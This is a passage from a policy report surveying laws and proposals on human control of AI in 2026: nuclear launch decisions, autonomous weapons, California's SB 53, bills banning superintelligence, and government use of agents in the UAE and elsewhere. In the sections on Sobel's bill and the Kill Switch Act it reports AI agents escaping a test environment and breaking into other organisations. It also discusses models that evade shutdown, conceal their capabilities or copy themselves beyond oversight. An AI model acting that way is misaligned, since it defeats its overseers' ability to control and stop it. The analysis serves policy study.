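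Biden and Xi used narrower wording when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn reports that China's official summary made the same point. The agreement covers only the final decision, and the two governments announced no way to verify compliance.

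India takes a similar position. In October 2026 its delegate told a General Assembly committee that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", according to The Tribune's *At UN, India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans, not AI*.

At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, and cautioned about AI in both early warning and command. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The appeal places no new demands on the parties, which have already given up nuclear weapons.

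### Meaningful human control of other weapons

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners against such weapons usually ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British organisation Article 36 introduced in 2013. The organisation argued that a machine should never apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them does not have enough control.

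Article 36 and others later turned the phrase into conditions. The weapon must be predictable and reliable. Its operator must understand the objective, how the weapon works and the place where it will be used, and must be able to act in time. Someone must be accountable for the result. A naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles for a few minutes over empty sea could meet these conditions. A drone that searches a city all day for people to attack probably could not, even with the same software. Control therefore depends on the target, area and duration of an attack as well as the machine.

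The idea of meaningful human control has since spread beyond weapons. The tracking and tracing tests for human control of AI agents, for instance, come from philosophers' attempts to define "meaningful". The idea grew out of concerns about the laws of war, the dignity of victims and responsibility for unlawful killing, not out of the case for tool AI. Even a crude autonomous mine could raise all three concerns.

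#### The American directive

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and a person need not approve each target. The directive does not ban any autonomous weapon as such, but it requires rigorous testing and, for many lethal autonomous weapons, reviews by senior officials before development and again before use.

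Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition. The proposal the panel approved would partly define it. Weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, switch to manual control if something failed, give operators adequate monitoring data, and record how they selected targets. These requirements resemble the five abilities in Article 14 of the EU AI Act, and both allow a system to act without prior human approval.

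Otherwise, Congress has mostly asked for information. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists a section of the fiscal 2026 defence act that requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive. A House proposal for 2027 would extend guidelines to AI that only recommends targets or helps plan operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Such software is a tool by Karnofsky's definition, but the proposal's drafters evidently recognise that advice can shape a decision to kill even when a person carries it out.

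#### Large majorities at the UN

In November 2023 a General Assembly committee approved the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons by a large majority. Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Later votes on the issue have also had large majorities.

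| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| General Assembly, late 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes some weeks before the full Assembly and with different attendance, so its totals are best compared with its own totals from other years. Support there rose by seven votes between 2025 and 2026, although the request became firmer. In 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, states called for completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", whereas in 2026 they urged negotiations.

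The most important change was in the US position. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024) but has opposed the resolutions since. In October 2026 it voted against one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus, while China abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. China says it would support a binding agreement once conditions are ripe, a position that a French analyst in the same article describes as calculated ambiguity.

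#### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States that want a treaty have mostly pursued it through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already restricts weapons such as landmines and bans blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Brazil and six other countries then proposed that the November review conference open negotiations. The United States wanted a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, Excélsior reports, while campaigners and the Red Cross wanted to finish within a year.

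The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, therefore insists that a treaty remains possible. About 100 countries had backed regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), which names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

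The Red Cross proposal is more precise than "human control". It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, ban those that target human beings directly, and restrict the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons is the closest arms control equivalent to a tool-AI rule because it would limit how a machine is designed. The experts could adopt the proposal, but as of December 2026 it is not legally binding.

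Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute also campaigns for limits on general AI, complained in Geneva that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks about the weapons. The two campaigns share some people, but the weapons campaign is older than the tool-only programme and has its own reasons and vocabulary.

### Tool AI, one role at a time?

These laws can look like tool-AI principles applied job by job. Karnofsky wanted software to calculate and a person to act. California law requires almost exactly that for insurers' denials, and the principle of positive human action does the same for nuclear launches. If legislators kept reserving more decisions for people, an AI agent might eventually be barred from doing anything important alone.

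Reserving specific decisions for people has practical advantages over a general design limit. A regulator can ask who denied a claim, what that person read and how long the review took, without having to measure autonomy or generality. Legislators can also reserve the decisions their voters care about most without banning a useful product.

Reserving a decision for people does not limit how capable a machine may be. A simple timer that launched a missile would break the nuclear principle, just as a superintelligence would, and Illinois applies its therapy rules to modest chatbots. Legislators also have to identify each decision in advance, and none of these statutes mentions the steps that advocates fear most, such as an agent copying itself to an outside server or acquiring computing power. A state could reserve many professional judgements for people without prohibiting those steps.

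These laws are best understood as limits on who may exercise certain kinds of authority over other people, and their history supports this reading. Californian and Illinois legislators relied on professional licensing and labour law, and the weapons debate grew out of the laws of war. AI advocates can help write such rules, as Encode did with the nuclear provision, but the principle behind that provision was already decades old.

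They therefore barely restrict the test system. None of them stops the company from training or selling the agent, or a customer from leaving it to work all weekend. None reserves writing code, paying invoices or bargaining with suppliers for people. In Utah the agent couldn't be a party to a supply contract, but it could conclude one for its customer. The Pentagon could buy the agent for office work, and the weapons directive would apply only if the agent became part of a weapon system.

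A customer in a regulated role would have to withhold certain tasks from the agent. An Illinois clinic could let the agent send bills but not counsel clients. A Californian employer could have it list underperforming staff, then ask a manager to decide whether to dismiss anyone.

California forbids software to deny or "delay" care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's agent could process thousands of treatment requests over a weekend and set the doubtful ones aside for a doctor, but a patient whose request waited until Monday as a result might argue that the agent had delayed care. To be safe, the insurer would need a clinician on duty that weekend, or an agent that passed doubtful requests on as promptly as any others.

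## Has any government capped AI capability or banned superintelligence?

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any national or state government has capped AI capability, limited the computation used to train AI systems, or banned superintelligence. The closest thing to an enacted ban was a measure that a city council in Indiana passed and the mayor vetoed.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models, but those laws concern how developers manage and disclose risks. Members of the British Parliament and the US Congress have introduced bills that go much further, though none is likely to become law soon.

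### The ban in Bloomington

On 4 November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, a university city in southern Indiana, voted for an ordinance to keep out AI that surpasses people in every domain. All seven members present supported it. Earlier that year, all nine members had supported a resolution, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which describes companies competing to build such systems.

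The Bloomington ordinance would ban distributing or deploying superintelligence within city limits. It covers technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" and of improving itself autonomously, according to Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026). Its operative clause doesn't mention development, so a company could apparently train a superintelligence in the city as long as nobody distributed or deployed it there.

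Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the ordinance, concedes that the city can't currently enforce it because experts disagree about where the threshold lies. He also accepts that a fine of $2,500 a day would mean nothing to OpenAI. He hopes hundreds of cities will pass similar bans and force state and federal lawmakers to take the subject seriously.

Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed the ordinance on 19 November. She doubted that the city had the legal authority to regulate superintelligence, asked how it could enforce a ban without monitoring private digital activity, and worried about the local research economy (Askins, 2026, *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns*). The council could override her with six votes at its meeting on 2 December, but no result had been confirmed by early December.

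Advocates of limits on AI were directly involved in the Bloomington ordinance. A campaigner quoted in RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026) thanks several expert witnesses for their testimony, including Anthony Aguirre, who wrote *Keep the Future Human*. But the ordinance is much narrower than what Aguirre proposes. It would not restrict a highly autonomous, general system with human-level ability, which Aguirre would allow only if the developer could guarantee its safety.

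Other American communities have restricted computation without meaning to restrict AI capability. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters decided roughly 45 local measures on data centres in the November midterm elections and passed about 33 restrictive ones. The voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A developer that can't build in one county can build in another, so these votes affect where a model is trained more than how capable it can become.

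### American laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for stricter duties. Most of the Act's duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

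These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
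- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 therefore names loss of control as a danger. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that such a model evades oversight. The EU's oversight rules mostly miss this danger. Developers must regularly send summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state.

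They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. So does a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone would not meet the first description, and whether it would meet the second is open to dispute.

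SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model or order its withdrawal. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk, breaking that promise would violate the law. But the company chooses the limit, and it can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows California's law, with the same computation and revenue thresholds, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has added a third frontier law, SB 315. None of the three laws sets a ceiling on what developers may build.

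Legislators in California and New York had approved stronger rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely before they began training it. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied to models based on their cost and computation, regardless of whether anyone used them in a risky setting. The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, contained a similar ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the version agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul omitted it.

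A developer could have satisfied both provisions with better safeguards while leaving its model as autonomous and general as before, so neither was a tool-only rule. The provisions would still have made some releases illegal, which none of the three enacted laws expressly does.

Congress may extend this approach nationwide. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. According to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which the federal government would adopt recent and pending state laws. A federal law based on current state laws would give the public more information about dangerous models but would not ban any.

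### Sobel's bill in Britain

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. That summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had found that its own models had compromised three organisations. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom, create criminal offences, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

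ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, drafted the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Sobel told the House of Commons that superintelligence "would not be a tool that we can leverage", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He called it an entity in its own right, able to improve and copy itself and to resist being switched off. He used "tool" much as tool-AI advocates do, to describe the machine's properties rather than its purpose.

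The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" in their work. It would also restrict "precursors", which Mondaq (2026) describes as resources or inputs that could materially contribute to building such a system. This restriction might matter more in practice than the ban, because officials could act on it before a superintelligence existed.

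Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support of the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. A backbencher's bill rarely passes without government support and parliamentary time. The Commons scheduled the second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, for Friday 13 November. By early December there was no confirmed report of a debate or vote.

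### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause and is the most demanding national legislative proposal discussed here.

According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, the ban would cover AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in most fields, or that can plan to weaken human authority or overthrow the American government. Nobody could develop, deploy, own or fund such a system. The ban would also cover systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading shutdown commands, launching unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of weapons of mass destruction or recursively improving themselves. These warning signs are traits of the system itself, whereas Sobel's precursors are inputs to development.

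According to Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor models for these traits throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Removing a model's ability to resist shutdown would be a design limit, but a narrow one, because the model could still work alone for days.

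The bill would suspend development of AI above 10^25 operations until the department had a working system of safety review. The leading models already exceed that level, so the pause would affect every major American developer. Aguirre's cap is a hundred times higher but permanent, while the bill's lasting limits depend on capability.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The government could dissolve a company and confiscate its assets, which the bill's sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Even employees who made no decisions could face a ten-year ban from the industry.

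The House and Senate versions were both still in committee in November. Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, a backer of the bill, urged her party to make a pause its first priority in the new Congress. But bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Donald Trump will still be president, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

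### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a less drastic bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), in July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a developer to slow or stop a system capable of catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

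Lieu and Moran's proposal goes further than the EU's Article 14, which gives a stop button to whoever oversees a high-risk system. Their proposal would also let a public official order the shutdown, whatever the system's intended use. The EU can already request that a developer withdraw a general-purpose model, but the American power would be designed for emergencies.

The bill uses cost and revenue thresholds to limit its duties to large developers. Such thresholds spare small firms, but they would also miss a small firm whose modified copy of a powerful model turned out to be dangerous. A duty that began only at deployment would also miss systems still being tested. It would have come too late for OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any customer had received them.

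A shutdown order also couldn't reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model, or an agent that has copied itself to a server nobody has identified.

### Would these laws stop the test system?

The test system is the agent that a customer leaves to work alone over a weekend. It is far from a tool, but it isn't superhuman, and the bills treat it quite differently.

| Text | What brings a system within it | Consequence | Would it stop the test system? |
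|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations | Disclosure and risk management | No |
| Bloomington's vetoed ordinance | Vastly outperforms any human and improves itself | Ban on distribution and deployment in the city | No |
| Sobel's bill | Can seriously damage national security by defeating human authorities | Ban on development, deployment and operation | Probably not |
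| AI Kill Switch Act | A powerful system from a large developer | Ability to shut it down, with a government power to order it | Only in an emergency |
| Sanders-Casar ban | Surpasses people in most fields, or shows a listed warning sign | Ban on development, deployment, ownership and funding | Possibly |
| Sanders-Casar pause | More than 10^25 training operations | Suspension until safety reviews begin | Probably, for a time |

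Under Sobel's definition, the test would be whether the agent could defeat the authorities, for instance by breaking into government networks and staying there. Its skill at accounting or programming wouldn't matter in itself. A program that could only hack might therefore meet the definition, while a system that surpassed every living mathematician might not. This suits a bill about national security, but "superintelligence" is a misleading name for what the bill would ban.

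Whether the Sanders-Casar ban covers an agent depends on whom the agent has to surpass, which the summaries don't specify. An agent with expert skill at most desk work already outperforms an ordinary person at most cognitive tasks, since few people are experts at more than one or two, but it falls short of the best specialist in each field. A prosecutor and a developer would presumably choose different comparisons.

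The warning signs are easier to apply. If the agent sometimes evaded a shutdown command, the company could not lawfully build or sell it, however modest its other abilities. If it always stopped when told to and showed none of the other traits, being able to run unattended from Friday to Monday would not make it illegal. So even this bill bans particular forms of uncontrolled behaviour and extreme capability, while allowing an autonomous agent that stays under control.

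### Britain's four guardrails

The British government opposes Sobel's ban and has also rejected a power to shut AI down. Members of the House of Lords had proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister, as a last resort, switch off data centres or AI systems that threatened human life, national security or critical infrastructure. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office told BBC News that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing systems elsewhere.

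Burnham's tone changed sharply that autumn. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was approaching a point where it might improve itself without human direction. Nations should therefore rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham proposed four guardrails for it:

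- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

The first guardrail requires more than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, because AI must actually do what people want. A government might conclude from it that nobody should build a self-improving system unless someone can show that the system will do what people want, but Burnham did not. His guardrails contain no ban, no cap on computation or capability, no limit on autonomy, no licence and no power to stop a model. He described self-improvement without human control as a dangerous tipping point, but none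 of the four guardrails would forbid a company from approaching it.

They also omit any means of enforcement. The government has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the expertise of its AI Security Institute. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Whatever leaders agree in 2027 will not be binding unless national legislatures act on it. Burnham has adopted the advocates' warning and much of their vocabulary, but he mainly proposes testing, disclosure and diplomacy.

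The prime minister's position may still help Sobel, because campaigners can now quote him when they ask how people will always retain control of a machine designed to escape it. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath had already asked in January whether the government would propose an international moratorium, and he thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

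### The American administration

President Trump has been more dismissive of binding rules. In September 2026, Axios reported that he claimed the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month, he said he would never "stifle" the industry, according to the Associated Press. Landes observes that his administration sees advanced AI largely as a contest with China and prefers voluntary commitments to binding safety rules.

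On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's term for all AI, and he had announced it at the United Nations a week earlier, according to The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026). Sanders wants to ban superintelligence in the older sense.

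The accord is less at odds with the rejection of guardrails than it appears, because Trump objects to government telling companies what they may build, and the accord leaves that decision to them. If an auditor found that a firm had ignored its own controls, the publicity could hurt, but the firm could still release the model.

### Can a legislature define superintelligence?

Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, compares the Bloomington ordinance to a ban on drugs that are "too strong". He doubts that anyone would know when software had crossed the line, and thinks it already has. The British Parliament has met the same difficulty. Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), which records a House of Lords exchange in January, describes both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can build it as matters of continuing debate.

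Advocates can reply that legislatures regulate many things they cannot define exactly, and that courts apply negligence law every day even though negligence has no precise boundary. But negligence cases usually come after an accident, and courts have had centuries of them to learn from. A ban on superintelligence has to work before one exists, and a criminal law that carries 20 years in prison needs a clearer boundary than a rule on damages.

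The bills try to solve this by using criteria that are easier to observe than intelligence. Sobel chose the power to defeat public authorities, but only the disaster the bill is meant to prevent would conclusively prove that a system had that power. Officials would have to infer it from tests, and a system might conceal what it could do. The Sanders-Casar warning signs look more practical because an evaluator can check whether a model ignores a shutdown command, although people could still dispute the significance of a single failure in thousands of trials.

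Computation is the clearest test because a prosecutor can count operations. It is also the least accurate, since a large training run may produce a harmless model and a small run may produce a dangerous one. Newsom made a similar objection to SB 1047.

### Can inspectors verify a limit?

Thomson's worry about surveillance is well founded for a city. Bloomington could learn that a resident was using a forbidden system only by looking at what people run on their computers or by persuading a distant company to explain its product. A national government would watch the developer and its data centres, which intrudes much less on private life.

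Stricter limits on training compute are harder to verify. A thousand H100 chips can perform about 10^18 operations per second at full speed. If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, a developer would need about 100,000 chips for 290 days to reach 10^27 operations. An installation of that size uses so much electricity that a government could hardly miss it. To reach 10^25 operations in the same time, the developer would need only about 1,000 chips, which are far easier to hide. Newer chips and better algorithms make verification harder each year.

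*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, measured in operations. The coalition would check compliance by tracking AI chips and verifying how they are used. It would also prohibit research that advanced towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify. According to the paper, the agreement would be technically sufficient today, but new development methods could weaken it, and the political will for it does not yet exist.

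The ban on research is the most troubling part. It may be necessary, because a laboratory that halved the computation needed for a dangerous model would in effect double the computing power of anyone breaking the rules. But inspectors can't count ideas as they count chips, and policing research papers would restrict freedom of inquiry far more than licensing data centres would.

### What if rivals carry on?

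If Britain or the United States stopped and China did not, a less cautious government might build superintelligence first. The Cabinet Office used a version of this argument against the shutdown power. The argument is especially strong for Britain, because American companies develop most of the leading models outside the country. A British ban would still affect Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, but the company could move the prohibited work abroad.

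ControlAI agrees that one country can't solve the problem alone and describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* calls for a "trust but verify" regime, and Sobel's bill would make negotiating one a legal duty. The Sanders-Casar bill would also direct the American government to seek international agreements. Advocates add that an uncontrollable system would endanger every country, including the one that built it, so a limit that binds all governments is in each government's own interest.

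This reply is persuasive only if governments believe the danger is real. A leader who expects the builder of a superintelligence to keep control of it will see a decisive advantage in building it first, and will suspect that a rival's proposal to pause is a trick. Two leaders who both expect to lose control have much less reason to race. Warnings from Xi and Burnham suggest that some governments are moving towards that view, but neither has offered to halt a training run.

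A domestic ban would be less risky if it took effect only once other major powers had adopted the same limit and begun to verify it. That would answer much of the objection about rivals, but any one of those powers could then block the ban. Sobel and Sanders have chosen to act without waiting for other countries, while negotiating with them. This sets an example, but their own countries would bear the risk that nobody follows.

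## Do governments themselves deploy and fund tools or agents?

Governments that decline to restrict AI companies can still choose which AI they buy and which research they fund. A ministry could require software that only advises its staff, and a science agency could favour designs that don't act on their own, without any new law. But several governments are buying agents, and public spending on the alternatives is small.

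### The Emirati plan for half of government

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gone furthest in adopting agents. On 23 April 2026, its cabinet announced that half of government sectors and services would move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making" within two years, according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM. The government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. China has adoption targets for agents too, but those also count devices such as phones.

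Leaders usually promise that AI will remain a tool, but Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, wrote on the day of the announcement that "AI is no longer a tool", because it now decides and executes as well as analysing (The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026)). He distinguished AI that calculates from AI that acts, as Karnofsky did, and said that his government was moving to AI that acts.

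The strategy his cabinet approved on 25 November is less bold, aiming for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A service in which an agent prepares the file and an official decides might count towards that target. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, reads the target similarly in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*. He thinks 50% is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple ones with many users. In complex areas, he thinks concerns about trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions.

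The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) describes a strategy for "assistive AI", while WAM's English version says "agentic", probably because they translate the same Arabic term differently. Readers of The National would therefore expect a helper rather than the system that acts alone suggested by WAM's wording.

The first agents work in procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. From March 2027 people will be able to use Mira, a conversational agent that handles government services, starting with areas such as work permits and passports. Ministers have their own system of 32 AI assistants, which analyse policies and laws and recommend decisions, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). That system is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, as long as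 ministers sometimes reject its advice.

### What stays with Emirati officials

Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, told a conference in Dubai in October that officials had mapped all government services and concluded that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI. They excluded the other 30% because a mistake would be too serious. Al Olama also drew a "red line" at decisions that affect a person's livelihood, "especially at this point", since nobody yet knows what the technology can do (Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026)).

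Read literally, this would reserve more decisions for people than any of the American state laws on insurance, dismissal or therapy. But it is a minister's remark on a panel, and it is hard to reconcile with the services the government has chosen. A work permit determines whether a foreigner can earn a living in the country, and a tax audit can ruin a small business. The government could resolve the conflict by letting agents grant applications while officials make every refusal, much as California does with medical insurance, but Al Olama's reported remarks don't indicate whether it will.

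Under a UAE design guide for government services, published in August, agents must explain the steps to the customer and get approval before taking any action. They must also pass exceptional cases to an employee and let the customer object, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026). The person approving the agent's work is therefore the applicant, who may not know whether the agent has applied the rules correctly. The official who presented the guide also described an assistant that plans and carries out the steps on its own, so the customer may only need to approve once, at the start.

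Every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning. Software and people audit the logs continuously, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*. Al Olama compared the system of permissions to a bank's, in which one employee makes a transaction and another checks it. Unlike a bank's checker, who can stop a payment before it leaves, an auditor reading a log finds the mistake afterwards.

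Someone on the panel also said that the institution deploying an agent, never the agent itself, is responsible for harm to a citizen. Gulf News attributes the statement to Al Olama, while WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026) attributes it to Gabon's digital minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba. This is the same as UNESCO's rule on responsibility, and it doesn't reduce the agent's autonomy.

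Gabriela Ramos, who led UNESCO's work on AI ethics, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former digital minister of Slovenia, call the Emirati plan "reckless" in *Beware of Government by AI*. They cite a Dutch system that wrongly accused about 35,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued 433,000 welfare recipients for A$1.7 billion in supposed debts.

Both were narrow systems that advocates of tool AI would permit, so if anything the cases show how much damage a government can do with tools, not that agents are worse. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh argue that agents would make the problem worse, and they name three risks. One agent can wrong thousands of people before anybody notices. When each of its decisions builds on the last, investigators may not be able to reconstruct what went wrong. AI systems also reverse the burden of proof, so citizens have to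 prove their innocence. The control tower's logs should help investigators, but they will do little to stop an error from spreading unless auditors read them very quickly. The design guide lets a wrongly accused person object, though they may still have to show that the agent was mistaken.

### American agencies and Albania's "minister"

The US government has no well-known equivalent of the Emirati target, but it is adopting agents too. In December 2025 the Food and Drug Administration gave all its employees the option of using agents for multi-step work such as managing meetings and supporting product reviews. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a research programme for which he directed the Department of Energy to build agents that test scientific hypotheses and automate research.

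A White House budget office memo of April 2025 requires agencies to maintain human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies can waive the requirement in some circumstances. Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, has a stricter rule in a trial that began in six states in January 2026. AI helps screen requests for certain treatments, but only a licensed clinician may refuse one.

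The Pentagon objected when the AI company Anthropic, one of its suppliers, wanted to limit autonomy through contract terms that barred the military from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. WTOP News' *Newsom orders government to consider AI harm in contract rules* (2026) reports that the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk early in 2026, which effectively shut it out of certain military contracts until a judge temporarily blocked the designation.

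The government's refusal to accept a limit on autonomy from a seller doesn't prove that the Pentagon wants weapons without human judgement, which its own directive still requires. The department may have objected to a company setting the terms. That interpretation is consistent with a June memorandum in which the White House told national security agencies to adopt AI rapidly and included provisions on vendor control, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a legal newsletter.

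Albania's experiment attracted more publicity and is harder to classify. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as his minister for public procurement. He promised to end corruption by gradually handing it decisions on public tenders, but set no firm date. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella, so a human official remained legally answerable. The government said little about who would check Diella's work. Diella is a tool if it only scores bids for officials. If it picks the winners, it acts as an agent, and Rama's formal responsibility would be little safeguard against a bad choice.

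### Rules for agents in Singapore and Oregon

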